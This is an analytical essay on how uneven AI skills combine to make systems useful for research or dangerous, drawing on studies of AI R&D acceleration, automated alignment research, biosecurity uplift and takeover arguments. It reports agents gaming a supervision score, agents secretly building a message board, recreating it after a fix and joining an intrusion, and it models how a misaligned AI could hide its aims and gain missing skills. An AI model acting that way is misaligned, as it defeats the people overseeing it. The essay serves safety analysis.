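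They then simulate a future in which AI also automates the production of ideas. If automation follows the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been very fast, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until AI has automated the last weak links, around 2060.

These dates depend heavily on assumptions. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity below 1, though they discuss evidence for this choice. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks firms automated in each year, a step they call a "heroic measurement". The model also covers an entire economy, and a single research project may need far fewer kinds of work.

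*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends Kremer's model, in which the qualities of tasks multiply, by letting workers choose how to divide their time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating the rest, and workers' income can rise because the tasks they still do become more valuable.

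For example, suppose a researcher divides ten hours equally among five tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time she spends on it. An AI system then takes over one task and does it half as well as she did. She can now spend 2.5 hours instead of two on each of the other four, which raises their quality by a quarter. Multiplying the five qualities together gives a total about 22% higher than before, since 0.5 × 1.25⁴ ≈ 1.22. This usually overstates the gain, because quality rarely keeps rising in proportion to time. Still, an AI that is clearly worse than a person at one task can improve the whole project if using it gives the person more time for the hard parts.

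### Two opposite estimates for AI research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated an elasticity for AI research itself, which measures how easily cognitive labour (the thinking that human or AI researchers do) can replace the computing power used for experiments. If it can't, a company could run a million brilliant AI researchers and their progress would still be limited by the chips available for experiments.

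One study estimated how the amount of research computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. It used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes. On this estimate, halving the relative price of computing leads companies to use about six times as much of it per employee.

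Whitfill and Wu's second model replaces raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments that a company could run. Frontier models keep growing, so an experiment that was close to the frontier in 2018 would be tiny by 2024's standards. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

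The two models give opposite results because computing got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. Labour's share of spending fell in both. In the first model, labour was becoming more expensive relative to computing, so the fall suggests that companies were replacing people with chips. In the second, labour was becoming cheaper relative to experiments. If companies could easily have replaced experiments with people, they would have spent relatively more on people, so the fall implies that the two are complements.

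Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The first has better data, but accounting for the size of frontier models changed its answer completely, which should not have happened if it were correct. The second assumes that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression, so its very close fit to the data isn't much evidence for it.

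The difference matters a great deal for predictions of runaway progress. In both models, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

Here F is research effort, which combines labour with either computing or experiments, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. If labour and computing are substitutes, better algorithms can cause explosive growth by themselves when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If they are complements, φ alone must be greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then also have produced explosive growth.

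Computing power isn't one of an AI system's skills, so even a correct elasticity wouldn't show whether good programming can make up for bad judgement. But some skills affect how much computing power a researcher needs. Someone who picks experiments well runs fewer of them, and someone who can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size of a frontier model can run a thousand with the computing power needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at this extrapolation. If it becomes better, that one skill will ease the computing bottleneck.

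### Success rates inside AI companies

OpenAI's description of research resembles the weakest-link rule. In its September 2026 account of research acceleration, OpenAI lists the steps needed to improve a model: designing a change, writing tests for it, building the infrastructure to try it at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour, and integrating the change into a major training run. A failure at any step can constrain the whole process. The company also expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, as Amdahl's law would predict.

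In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By type of work, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 69% for communicating, 43% for building, and 25% for writing code that runs finished models.

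Suppose a small project consists of building an experiment, monitoring it and communicating the results. Each combination rule gives a different score:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | lowest of 43%, 79% and 69% | 43% |
| Mean | (43 + 79 + 69) / 3 | 64% |
| Product | 0.43 × 0.79 × 0.69 | 23% |

None of these is the speed-up. The product is the chance that agents would complete the project without help if the three stages were independent and they had one attempt at each. But when an agent gets stuck, a researcher usually steps in, and the project continues. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of the complex coding tasks, but it counts a task as failed if the agent finished it after a person gave it a hint. Such help is common. In OpenAI's September data, people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks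 of four to eight hours.

The same success rates can produce different speed-ups, depending on how long each stage and any checking take. If the three stages originally took equal time, agents save all of that time when they succeed, and people redo every failure from scratch, then on average 36% of the work is left and the project goes 2.8 times faster. If people also have to check everything the agents do, and checking takes a fifth as long as the original work, the speed-up falls to 1.8. If building takes 80% of the time and the other stages 10% each, it falls to 1.4.

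The estimates also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that people may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise since March could come from better choices about which tasks to give agents. More importantly, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote in September, so if the weakest skill is deciding what to work on, the data hardly cover it.

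Interviews with OpenAI's researchers suggest that an AI's weakest skill might limit research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers criticised the agents' research judgement, and when asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their edge in ideas.

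OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, the first figure would imply that agents make a team about 1.7 times as productive, because 60% of the people could do the work of the whole team. The same calculation for computing power gives 1.4. People are bad at estimating their own productivity, and nobody had to make the trade, but they probably would not offer to give up so much for an agent whose weakest skill made it useless.

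Outside assessors found an acceleration of a similar size at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to The Rundown AI, the main published result was that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of this acceleration.

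By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. If that 26% had taken no human time and Claude had contributed nothing else, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35. A speed-up of 1.9 would require saving 47% of the time. The two figures may still be consistent, since Claude's share may have grown by October and Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. Counting only the tasks an AI system can handle nearly alone would therefore understate its usefulness.

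*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasizes METR's conclusion that no observed bottleneck was strong enough to prevent further acceleration. This is the best evidence against a strict weakest-link view of AI research, but outsiders can't examine it properly because the bottleneck analysis is redacted. METR also observed a company over time, without a comparison group. And a bottleneck can be invisible until the steps before it speed up enough to exceed its capacity, as Anthropic's code reviewers discovered.

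Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Amdahl's law predicts this result if writing code was never the slow part of the work.

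Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been more optimistic than his company's report, or things may have changed in a few weeks. But his statement and the report could both be true. If improvements get harder to find as models get better, a lab needs increasing research effort to keep up a steady pace, and AI could be supplying much of that effort.

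### Useful work that needs few skills

Even if a research programme needs many skills, an AI system can be very useful by doing one part of it extremely well. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can't design an experiment or write a paper, but biologists who do both use its predictions in their work. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that discovered algorithmic improvements which cut the training time of language models by 1%, a small saving on a very large expense.

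In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found along the way. Such work has traditionally taken experts years, and verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

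This work doesn't require much research judgement from the model, because a program checks each proof and accepts it only if every step is valid. The job used to depend on rare human patience. With the proof checker, Claude needs only one successful attempt, and a hundred failures waste only computing power.

Someone still has to choose what to prove, because even a perfect proof of an unimportant property would be worthless. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs for a type of chip can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of error. However, people need to choose only once for each kind of property, and Claude can then do the laborious part for many libraries.

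Checking becomes harder when people have to do part of it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, revised 14 others that day, and made further corrections later in the month. The errors were few for such a large release, but each one needed attention from someone who could understand the argument.

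No single rule for combining skills fits all these cases, because how much an AI system's weakest skill limits its usefulness depends on the research people want it to do. One strong skill can be enough for a task with an automatic checker, but gaps matter much more in a research programme that has to produce its own questions and standards.

### Alignment research with and without a measurable result

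OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. This is true to the extent that the two jobs need the same skills. A lot of alignment research is ordinary machine learning, in which people train models, run tests and compare scores. Other alignment problems are closer to philosophy or to judging a legal argument, and nobody can settle them by running a test.

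In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research. Empirical work tests ideas by experiment, and in the easiest cases progress can be measured with a number. Conceptual work includes thinking about how AI systems might go wrong and whether a general approach to safety could succeed. Researchers can judge it only by following the arguments, and competent people often disagree about which arguments are good.

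Google DeepMind's safety case for scheming involves both empirical and conceptual questions. One empirical question is whether Gemini can solve a set of stealth challenges. An AI system could help answer it by writing harder challenges or finding ways to make Gemini perform better. The outside reviewers also disagreed with the company about a conceptual question, whether stealth and situational awareness are both necessary for severe harm, and no benchmark score could have resolved that disagreement.

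In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic tested how far AI can get on a problem with a measurable result. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. This stands in for people someday supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that training closes, where 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 100% means it does as well as it would with perfect supervision.

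Human researchers spent seven days improving the best existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Claude agents then closed 97% in another five days, using about 800 hours of combined agent time at a cost of $18,000. Claude did far better than people on this problem, despite any weaknesses it had as a researcher, because it could try an idea, read the score and try again.

The weaknesses reappeared when the score stopped measuring what the researchers cared about. Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct and told the strong model to pick it, bypassing the weak teacher. People spotted this and excluded such results. The agents' best method closed 94% of the gap on new maths problems but only 47% on new coding problems. When Anthropic tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, the method produced no statistically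 significant improvement.

Someone therefore had to notice the cheating, choose a test that resembled the real problem, and decide what the disappointing results meant. A clear score greatly reduced the need for judgement but did not remove it. The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up the search for better methods on problems like this one, but much weaker evidence that it can find methods that matter for frontier models.

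Conceptual research has no score to measure proposals by, so repetition helps much less. Suppose an AI system produces 100 proposals for making advanced AI safe, and five of them are good. Human reviewers accept 90% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones. On average, they accept 4.5 good proposals and 9.5 bad ones, so only 32% of what they accept is good. If the system produces 1,000 proposals of the same quality, the reviewers have ten times as much to read and the share stays at 32%. But if better reviewing cuts the acceptance rate for bad proposals from 10% to 1%, the share rises to 83%.

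Here the limiting skill is telling good work from bad, and greater productivity elsewhere can't make up for weakness in it. The result can be even worse than the weakest-link rule implies. If the AI system writes more persuasively but gets no better at alignment, reviewers may accept 20% of the bad proposals, and the share of accepted proposals that are good falls to 19%. All three combination rules assume that improving a capability never reduces the total, but this assumption can fail in conceptual research because a convincing mistake may lead people to trust an unsafe system.

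Carlsmith describes two ways to evaluate AI research of this kind. People can examine the output by checking the arguments on their own or with help from other AI systems. They can also examine the process that produced it, for instance by looking for signs that a model is holding back or trying to mislead them. People can use the second approach without solving the conceptual problem, but they need good methods for understanding how AI systems behave and why.

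Many of those methods are empirical. Researchers can plant a known flaw in a model and measure how often a technique finds it, or have one model write subtly flawed arguments and measure how often reviewers catch the mistakes. Carlsmith therefore hopes that AI can first automate much of the empirical work, and that the results will make it safer to rely on AI for the conceptual work. This order is sensible because it starts where a jagged system is most useful and applies that strength to the skill most likely to limit the rest. Its weak point is that a technique that finds every planted flaw may still miss real flaws that nobody thought to plant, and deciding how far to trust the technique is itself a conceptual problem.

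## How people, tools and other models supply missing skills

In Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, the agents were very good at searching for methods but couldn't be trusted to judge them. People supplied that judgment by checking the results and throwing out the ones that came from cheating. A rule for combining skills, whether weakest-link or additive, therefore applies to all the people, tools and models working on a task, not just to one model.

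### Effective capability

The effective capability on an axis is the best level available from the model, its users, their tools and any other models they can call on. If source i has level x on capability k, the effective capability is

$$e_k = \max_i x_{ik}$$

Under the weakest-link rule, the outcome then depends on the lowest of these values:

$$\min_k e_k = \min_k \max_i x_{ik}$$

Suppose a model has levels of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 on four skills, and an outcome requires at least 0.7 on all of them. On its own, the model fails because its third skill is too low. It passes with help from a person who has 0.8 on that skill, even if that person has only 0.2 on the other three and would do worse alone than the model.

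| Rule | Model alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (weakest-link) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mean (additive) | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.875 |
| Highest (any-one) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Getting a missing skill from people, tools or other AI systems makes the most difference under the weakest-link rule. It helps a little under the additive rule. Under the any-one rule it makes no difference in this case, because the person's best skill is weaker than the model's best.

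Getting missing skills from people, tools or other models helps research, but it weakens safety arguments that rely on a model lacking a capability. Google DeepMind's argument about scheming requires the model to lack stealth or situational awareness. If another model could supply the missing ability, the developer would have to show that the two models together lack it.

### Teams of specialists

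Two models that are each safe alone can be dangerous together. Suppose an attack requires at least 0.7 in both hacking and persuasion. One model has 0.9 in hacking and 0.2 in persuasion, and the other has the reverse. A company that tested them separately would correctly clear both, but together they have 0.9 in both skills. This can't happen under the any-one rule, because either model would be dangerous by itself.

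*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives a similar example for companies. Its imaginary coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and its writers score 1 for coding and 9 for writing. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding score and its average writing score. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of each has a competence of 5.

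Taking the best level on each axis would give the mixed team 9. The average is more realistic if everyone has to do some of both jobs, and the maximum if the coders have the skill and time to do all the coding. Effective capability is therefore an upper limit on what a team can do, and a team gets close to it only if it gives each task to the right member.

Copies of a single model don't fill each other's gaps, because they all have the same ones. If the jagged system from earlier scores 1 for persuasion, a million copies of it still have an effective capability of 1. Different tools and instructions can make copies more varied, though. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial report that no single agent could produce. One agent searches for company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a coordinating agent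 hands out the work and writes the summary.

They call a network of such agents a "patchwork AGI" if its members can together do the full range of what people can do. How soon one might appear depends partly on transaction costs, the time and money needed to connect agents and pass work between them. If these costs stay high, few agents will work together and the gaps will remain. A better coordinating agent could remove many gaps at once.

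The team therefore also needs to be good at coordination. In the example from Imas and colleagues, adding two people who are bad at both coding and writing but good at coordinating raises the output of 12 specialists from 165 to 182. AI agents have often coordinated poorly. In 2025 research cited by Imas and colleagues, teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, for reasons such as losing information when one agent handed work to another. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current teams.

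Improvements in coordination are hard to detect by testing models individually. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical paper on populations of agents, points out that an operator could create new group abilities by improving only how agents exchange messages, which would leave each agent's test scores unchanged.

### Why teams fall short of their best members

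On average, a person and an AI working together do worse than the better of the two would alone, so they don't always make full use of each other's strengths. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person above 70% of those working without AI. But in the 171 results that also covered AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations.

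Part of this gap may be a statistical artefact. The higher of two noisy averages is more likely to have benefited from luck, which makes the better performer look slightly better than it is. The results also varied widely between experiments. Still, the same three researchers found this pattern in an earlier analysis of mostly older kinds of AI, so it's probably real.

A pair can fall short because neither member knows who is better at each task. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that a research team work out whether the person or the AI has shown more competence at each task, and decide in advance when a person needs to review the AI's work. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, since some tasks are easier to divide than others.

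Even when a team knows who is better at each step, it may do well not to assign every step that way. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to do a step. A person can do it manually, a person can have AI do it and then check the output (augmentation), or AI can do it and pass the output straight to the next step (automation). An AI chain is a run of automated steps that ends in an augmented one, and the person checks only the output of that last step.

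One of their examples is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. Suppose she asks an AI to analyse the data and draft the report in a single request. Each attempt takes her 30 minutes to set up and check, and 80% of attempts succeed, so she spends 37.5 minutes on average. She can fetch the data herself in 10 minutes. Asking the AI to fetch it in a separate request would take her 15 minutes per attempt and succeed 90% of the time, or 16.7 minutes on average, so it is faster to do that step herself.

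But she can also ask AI to fetch the data as part of the original request. She still has only the report to check, but the chance of success falls from 80% to 72% and her average time rises to 41.7 minutes. This is still the fastest arrangement, because fetching the data herself would bring the average to 47.5 minutes, even though she is better at that step than AI.

Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in data on how people use AI at work. Steps done by AI tend to be next to each other, and people do more of the steps suited to AI themselves when those steps are scattered through a job. The evidence is indirect, partly because a GPT model supplied the order of steps in each job. If the pattern holds, it has a drawback for safety, because people see less of the intermediate work as chains get longer and so have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

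### What a model adds to an actor's existing means

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies similar reasoning to dangerous capabilities. It compares a harmful outcome to a gate at the top of a ladder. Each actor starts with some of the rungs, such as expertise, money, materials or access, and AI can add others. A test should therefore measure what the model adds to the tools the actor already has.

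The same model can make very different contributions. Suppose it supplies knowledge at a level of 0.9 and nothing else, and a harmful project requires at least 0.7 on three axes:

| Actor | Knowledge | Practical skill | Materials and access | Lowest without AI | Lowest with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Equipped organisation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
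| State programme | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the organisation crosses the threshold because of the model, since the novice would fail and the state programme would succeed either way. The added danger is greatest for actors who lack only what AI can supply, and a test on novices alone would miss it. CSIS also counts changes in speed, scale and concealment, so the model could still make the state programme more dangerous.

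The ladder image is slightly misleading because it suggests that any added help brings an actor closer to succeeding. CSIS's own examples follow the weakest-link rule. For instance, AI can explain how to enrich uranium, but the actor still needs centrifuges.

Two studies of novices in biology show how much the type of missing skill matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems that could be solved at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, as in many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed.

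Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI also helps in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work on a series of laboratory tasks for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the AI group got somewhat further through the intermediate steps.

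So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much stronger.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This could be because AI supplied knowledge but the novices still lacked practical skill. However, the two studies used different people and tasks, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for the weakest-link rule. According to the review, the benefit may also depend on the user's expertise. Neither study measured how much AI helps people already skilled at laboratory work, who are closer to the equipped organisation in the table.

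### Who can get help

Research laboratories can openly fill gaps in a model's skills. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments. The researchers designed the experiments, worked at the bench and judged whether each result met the criteria. They could hire more people or buy better equipment if the model turned out to be bad at something else.

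When help is for sale, the weakest-link rule becomes partly additive. Suppose a project requires level t on each capability k, the model has level x, and each unit of missing capability costs c to supply. The project can go ahead with a budget B if

$$\sum_k c_k \max(0,\ t_k - x_k) \le B$$

If every skill costs the same to supply and the budget covers a total shortfall of 0.5, the model can be 0.5 short on one skill or 0.25 short on each of two. A smaller gap in one skill leaves more money to fill a larger gap in another. The rule isn't fully additive, because a skill above its required level saves no money. It also becomes a strict weakest-link rule again for any skill that nobody can supply at an affordable price.

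A malicious user can also look for missing skills and resources elsewhere, but they are harder to get. Most experts would refuse to help with an attack, and asking them might alert the police. Some materials aren't for sale. Governments and large organisations face much smaller obstacles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says the risk of people using AI to seize power will probably come earlier than the risk of AI taking over by itself, because a takeover is easier when AI is helping people who already have a lot of power. Such people can supply money, legal authority and physical force, which the AI would otherwise have to acquire.

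A misaligned AI system acting alone has to get help without anyone realising what the help is for. If it needs help with three skills, and each request has an independent 20% chance of revealing its purpose, the system has only a 51% chance of avoiding detection on all three. Each missing skill adds a step that can fail, so the danger from such a system follows the weakest-link rule more closely than research usefulness does.

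However, the helpers may not need to know what they are contributing to. Tomašev and colleagues describe a group of agents that sets its own goals and hires people for narrow tasks, including physical ones. A person who sees only one small task may have no reason to be suspicious.

AI systems can also get help from one another. Before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. According to Imas and colleagues, about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the intrusion. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI discovered earlier activity of this kind only after it caused an outage. The company fixed the immediate weakness and resumed training, but the agents recreated the channel within days.

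This is strong evidence that agents can coordinate without permission and that people can fail to stop them even after a warning, but weaker evidence that agents can supply skills that others lack. The agents were probably similar, so the message board may have given them more workers and shared discoveries without giving them any skill they all lacked.

When experts are available and the danger comes from an AI system acting alone, research usefulness is therefore closer to additive than danger is. The difference shrinks or even reverses in other cases. A state that wants to misuse AI can buy most of what it needs. Conceptual alignment research depends on judgement that few people have, and money can't quickly produce more people who have it.

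### Using one superpower to gain the others

An AI system that can't get a missing skill from others might develop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, lists six "superpowers" that would be particularly useful for taking over the world:

- improving its own intelligence
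- strategic planning
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- making money

A system could use one narrow skill to gain many others. For example, a system that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, a system first becomes the main force behind its own improvement and gains whatever superpowers it lacks. It then prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and acts openly only when ready. If this is possible, a system's weakness in one skill protects people only until the system uses a stronger skill to fix it.

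This argument depends on Bostrom's definition of a superpower as an ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. A system that is better at hacking than any individual person doesn't qualify, and it would face defenders with their own AI tools. Bostrom also argues that strength in a few narrow areas would be enough to take over much of the accessible universe eventually, but this claim is about a patient actor with no opponents, and an AI system that still has to get past people is in a much harder position.

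The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. He pointed out that human brains had already grown a great deal before people became powerful, and that an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over it. This is a fair objection to a general law that intelligence brings power, but it is less effective against the narrower claim that a system with superhuman skill at AI research could use it to improve its other skills, since AI research involves improving AI systems.

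A more practical reply is that gaining new skills takes time and resources, and any step can fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that extra options can't reduce the best result a system can expect if its old options remain available, keep their value and require no more resources than before. But acquiring resources may use up time, change the situation or provoke a response that makes them less valuable. In the reading group, one participant worried about an AI that used superhuman trading skill to acquire much of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before letting a single trader become so dominant.

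Suppose a system with one superpower needs two more skills. It has a 70% chance of gaining the first and, if it does, a 70% chance of gaining the second. As in the AND-gate model, the chance of gaining both is the product, 49%. If people also have a 5% chance each month of discovering and stopping the project, a system that needs a year succeeds only 26% of the time, while one that needs a month succeeds 47% of the time. Much of the disagreement about Bostrom's argument is therefore about how quickly a system could gain the skills it lacks.

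*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a similar reply, that a superintelligence would still depend on people for resources, which would let them intervene. It rejects this reply because a superintelligence could probably get resources by itself, for instance by manipulating the economy or hacking. But it defines a superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually all areas of interest. Such a system has no important gaps in its skills, so the argument doesn't show that a system with only one superpower could fill its gaps.

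People's ability to interrupt the process is least reassuring when an AI system's strong skill is AI research. If a hacking system tries to learn persuasion, it has to hide this from its developer, but if a research system proposes a way to make the next model more persuasive or better at long-term planning, the developer may fund the work.

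## The shape of the region under each pair of rules

A developer could refuse to fund such work and keep the next model bad at persuasion. Whether this would keep the model manageable depends on the rule for danger, and whether the model would still help with research depends on the rule for usefulness. Danger and usefulness could each follow any of the three rules, so there are nine pairs, and the useful-but-manageable region has a different shape under each pair.

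Two capabilities are enough to show how the pairs of rules differ. Suppose each capability ranges from 0 to 1, so every possible profile is a point in a square with an area of 1. A system is useful if its combined score for usefulness is at least 0.5, and dangerous if its combined score for danger is at least 0.7. The combined score is the lower of the two levels under the weakest-link rule, their mean under the additive rule, and the higher of the two under the any-one rule. The area of the region is the share of possible profiles that are useful but not dangerous.

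### Areas for two capabilities

Useful profiles fill 0.25 of the square if research needs both capabilities, because each level must then be in the top half of its range. They fill 0.5 if usefulness is additive and 0.75 if either capability is enough. Dangerous profiles fill 0.09 if danger needs both capabilities (0.3 × 0.3), 0.18 if it is additive, and 0.51 if either is enough (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

For six of the nine pairs, every dangerous profile is also useful, so the region's area is the difference between these figures. Under the other three pairs, a lopsided system can be dangerous without being useful, so subtracting would remove too much. For example, if research needs both capabilities and either is enough for danger, the region contains only systems with both levels between 0.5 and 0.7, and its area is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

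| | Danger needs both | Danger is additive | Either is enough for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needs both | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Usefulness is additive | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Either is enough for research | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

The region with area 0.04 is a small square near the middle of the diagram. The region with area 0.16 is an L-shaped strip where the weaker capability is between 0.5 and 0.7 and the stronger one can be as high as 1. The region with area 0.24 is an inverted L where the stronger capability is between 0.5 and 0.7 and the weaker one can be as low as 0. When both rules are additive, the region is a diagonal band in which one capability can fall as the other rises.

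Both regions with an area of 0.08 are triangles, but they contain mostly different systems. The first region applies when research needs both capabilities and danger is additive, and the second applies when usefulness is additive and either capability is enough for danger. A system with levels of 0.85 and 0.52 is in the first region but is too dangerous to be in the second. A system with levels of 0.65 and 0.4 is in the second region but isn't useful under the first pair of rules.

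The 0.41 region is the half of the square above the diagonal, minus a small square at its top corner. The 0.57 and 0.66 regions each cover most of the diagram, leaving out systems that are bad at both things and systems that are very good at both.

The even system from earlier, with 6 out of 10 for everything, is in the region under all nine pairs. If a system's two levels are equal, their minimum, mean and maximum are the same, so every rule gives the same result. The differences in area come entirely from systems with uneven profiles.

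A region's area is the share of possible profiles it contains. It doesn't measure how likely a real system is to fall there, because developers don't pick profiles at random from the square. If capabilities tend to rise together, most real systems will be near the diagonal, where the choice of rules matters least. A region with an area of 0.66 could contain no system that anyone will ever build, and the tiny square could contain next year's best model.

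The areas also depend on the scale. If examiners squared every level and both thresholds, the area of 0.16 would become 0.30, even though the region would contain the same AI systems. But for the four pairs without an additive rule, no such rescaling can create or remove a region, so its existence is a more reliable result than its size.

### Danger before usefulness

Some people expect AI to become dangerous before it becomes useful. We can represent this by swapping the thresholds, so that a system is useful from 0.7 and dangerous from 0.5. On a single scale of capability, the region would disappear.

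With two capabilities, the region is non-empty if some useful system has a danger score below 0.5. The next table gives the lowest danger score that a useful system can have under each pair of rules.

| | Danger needs both | Danger is additive | Either is enough for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needs both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Usefulness is additive | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Either is enough for research | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

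If research needs both capabilities, every useful system has at least 0.7 on each, so it is dangerous under any rule. If either capability is enough for research, a system with 0.7 on one and zero on the other is useful. Its danger score is zero if danger needs both capabilities, and 0.35 if danger is additive.

Of the four pairs without an additive rule, only the pair in which either capability is enough for research but danger needs both leaves a region. This region has an area of 0.30 and consists of specialists that score at least 0.7 on one capability and less than 0.5 on the other. Two pairs with an additive rule also leave a region. Its area is 0.09 when either capability is enough for research and danger is additive, and 0.01 when usefulness is additive and danger needs both.

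The specialists' region is very robust. As long as danger requires some minimum level of both capabilities, a system that completely lacks one is safe, even if it is excellent at the other. So someone who is sure that systems become dangerous before they become useful for research, on any overall measure of capability, could still hope to get a lot of research out of specialists like AlphaFold.

But this region is also the most exposed to outside help, because two specialists with opposite strengths may be dangerous together. A developer who relied on specialists would have to keep them from working together, or at least check what they could do as a team.

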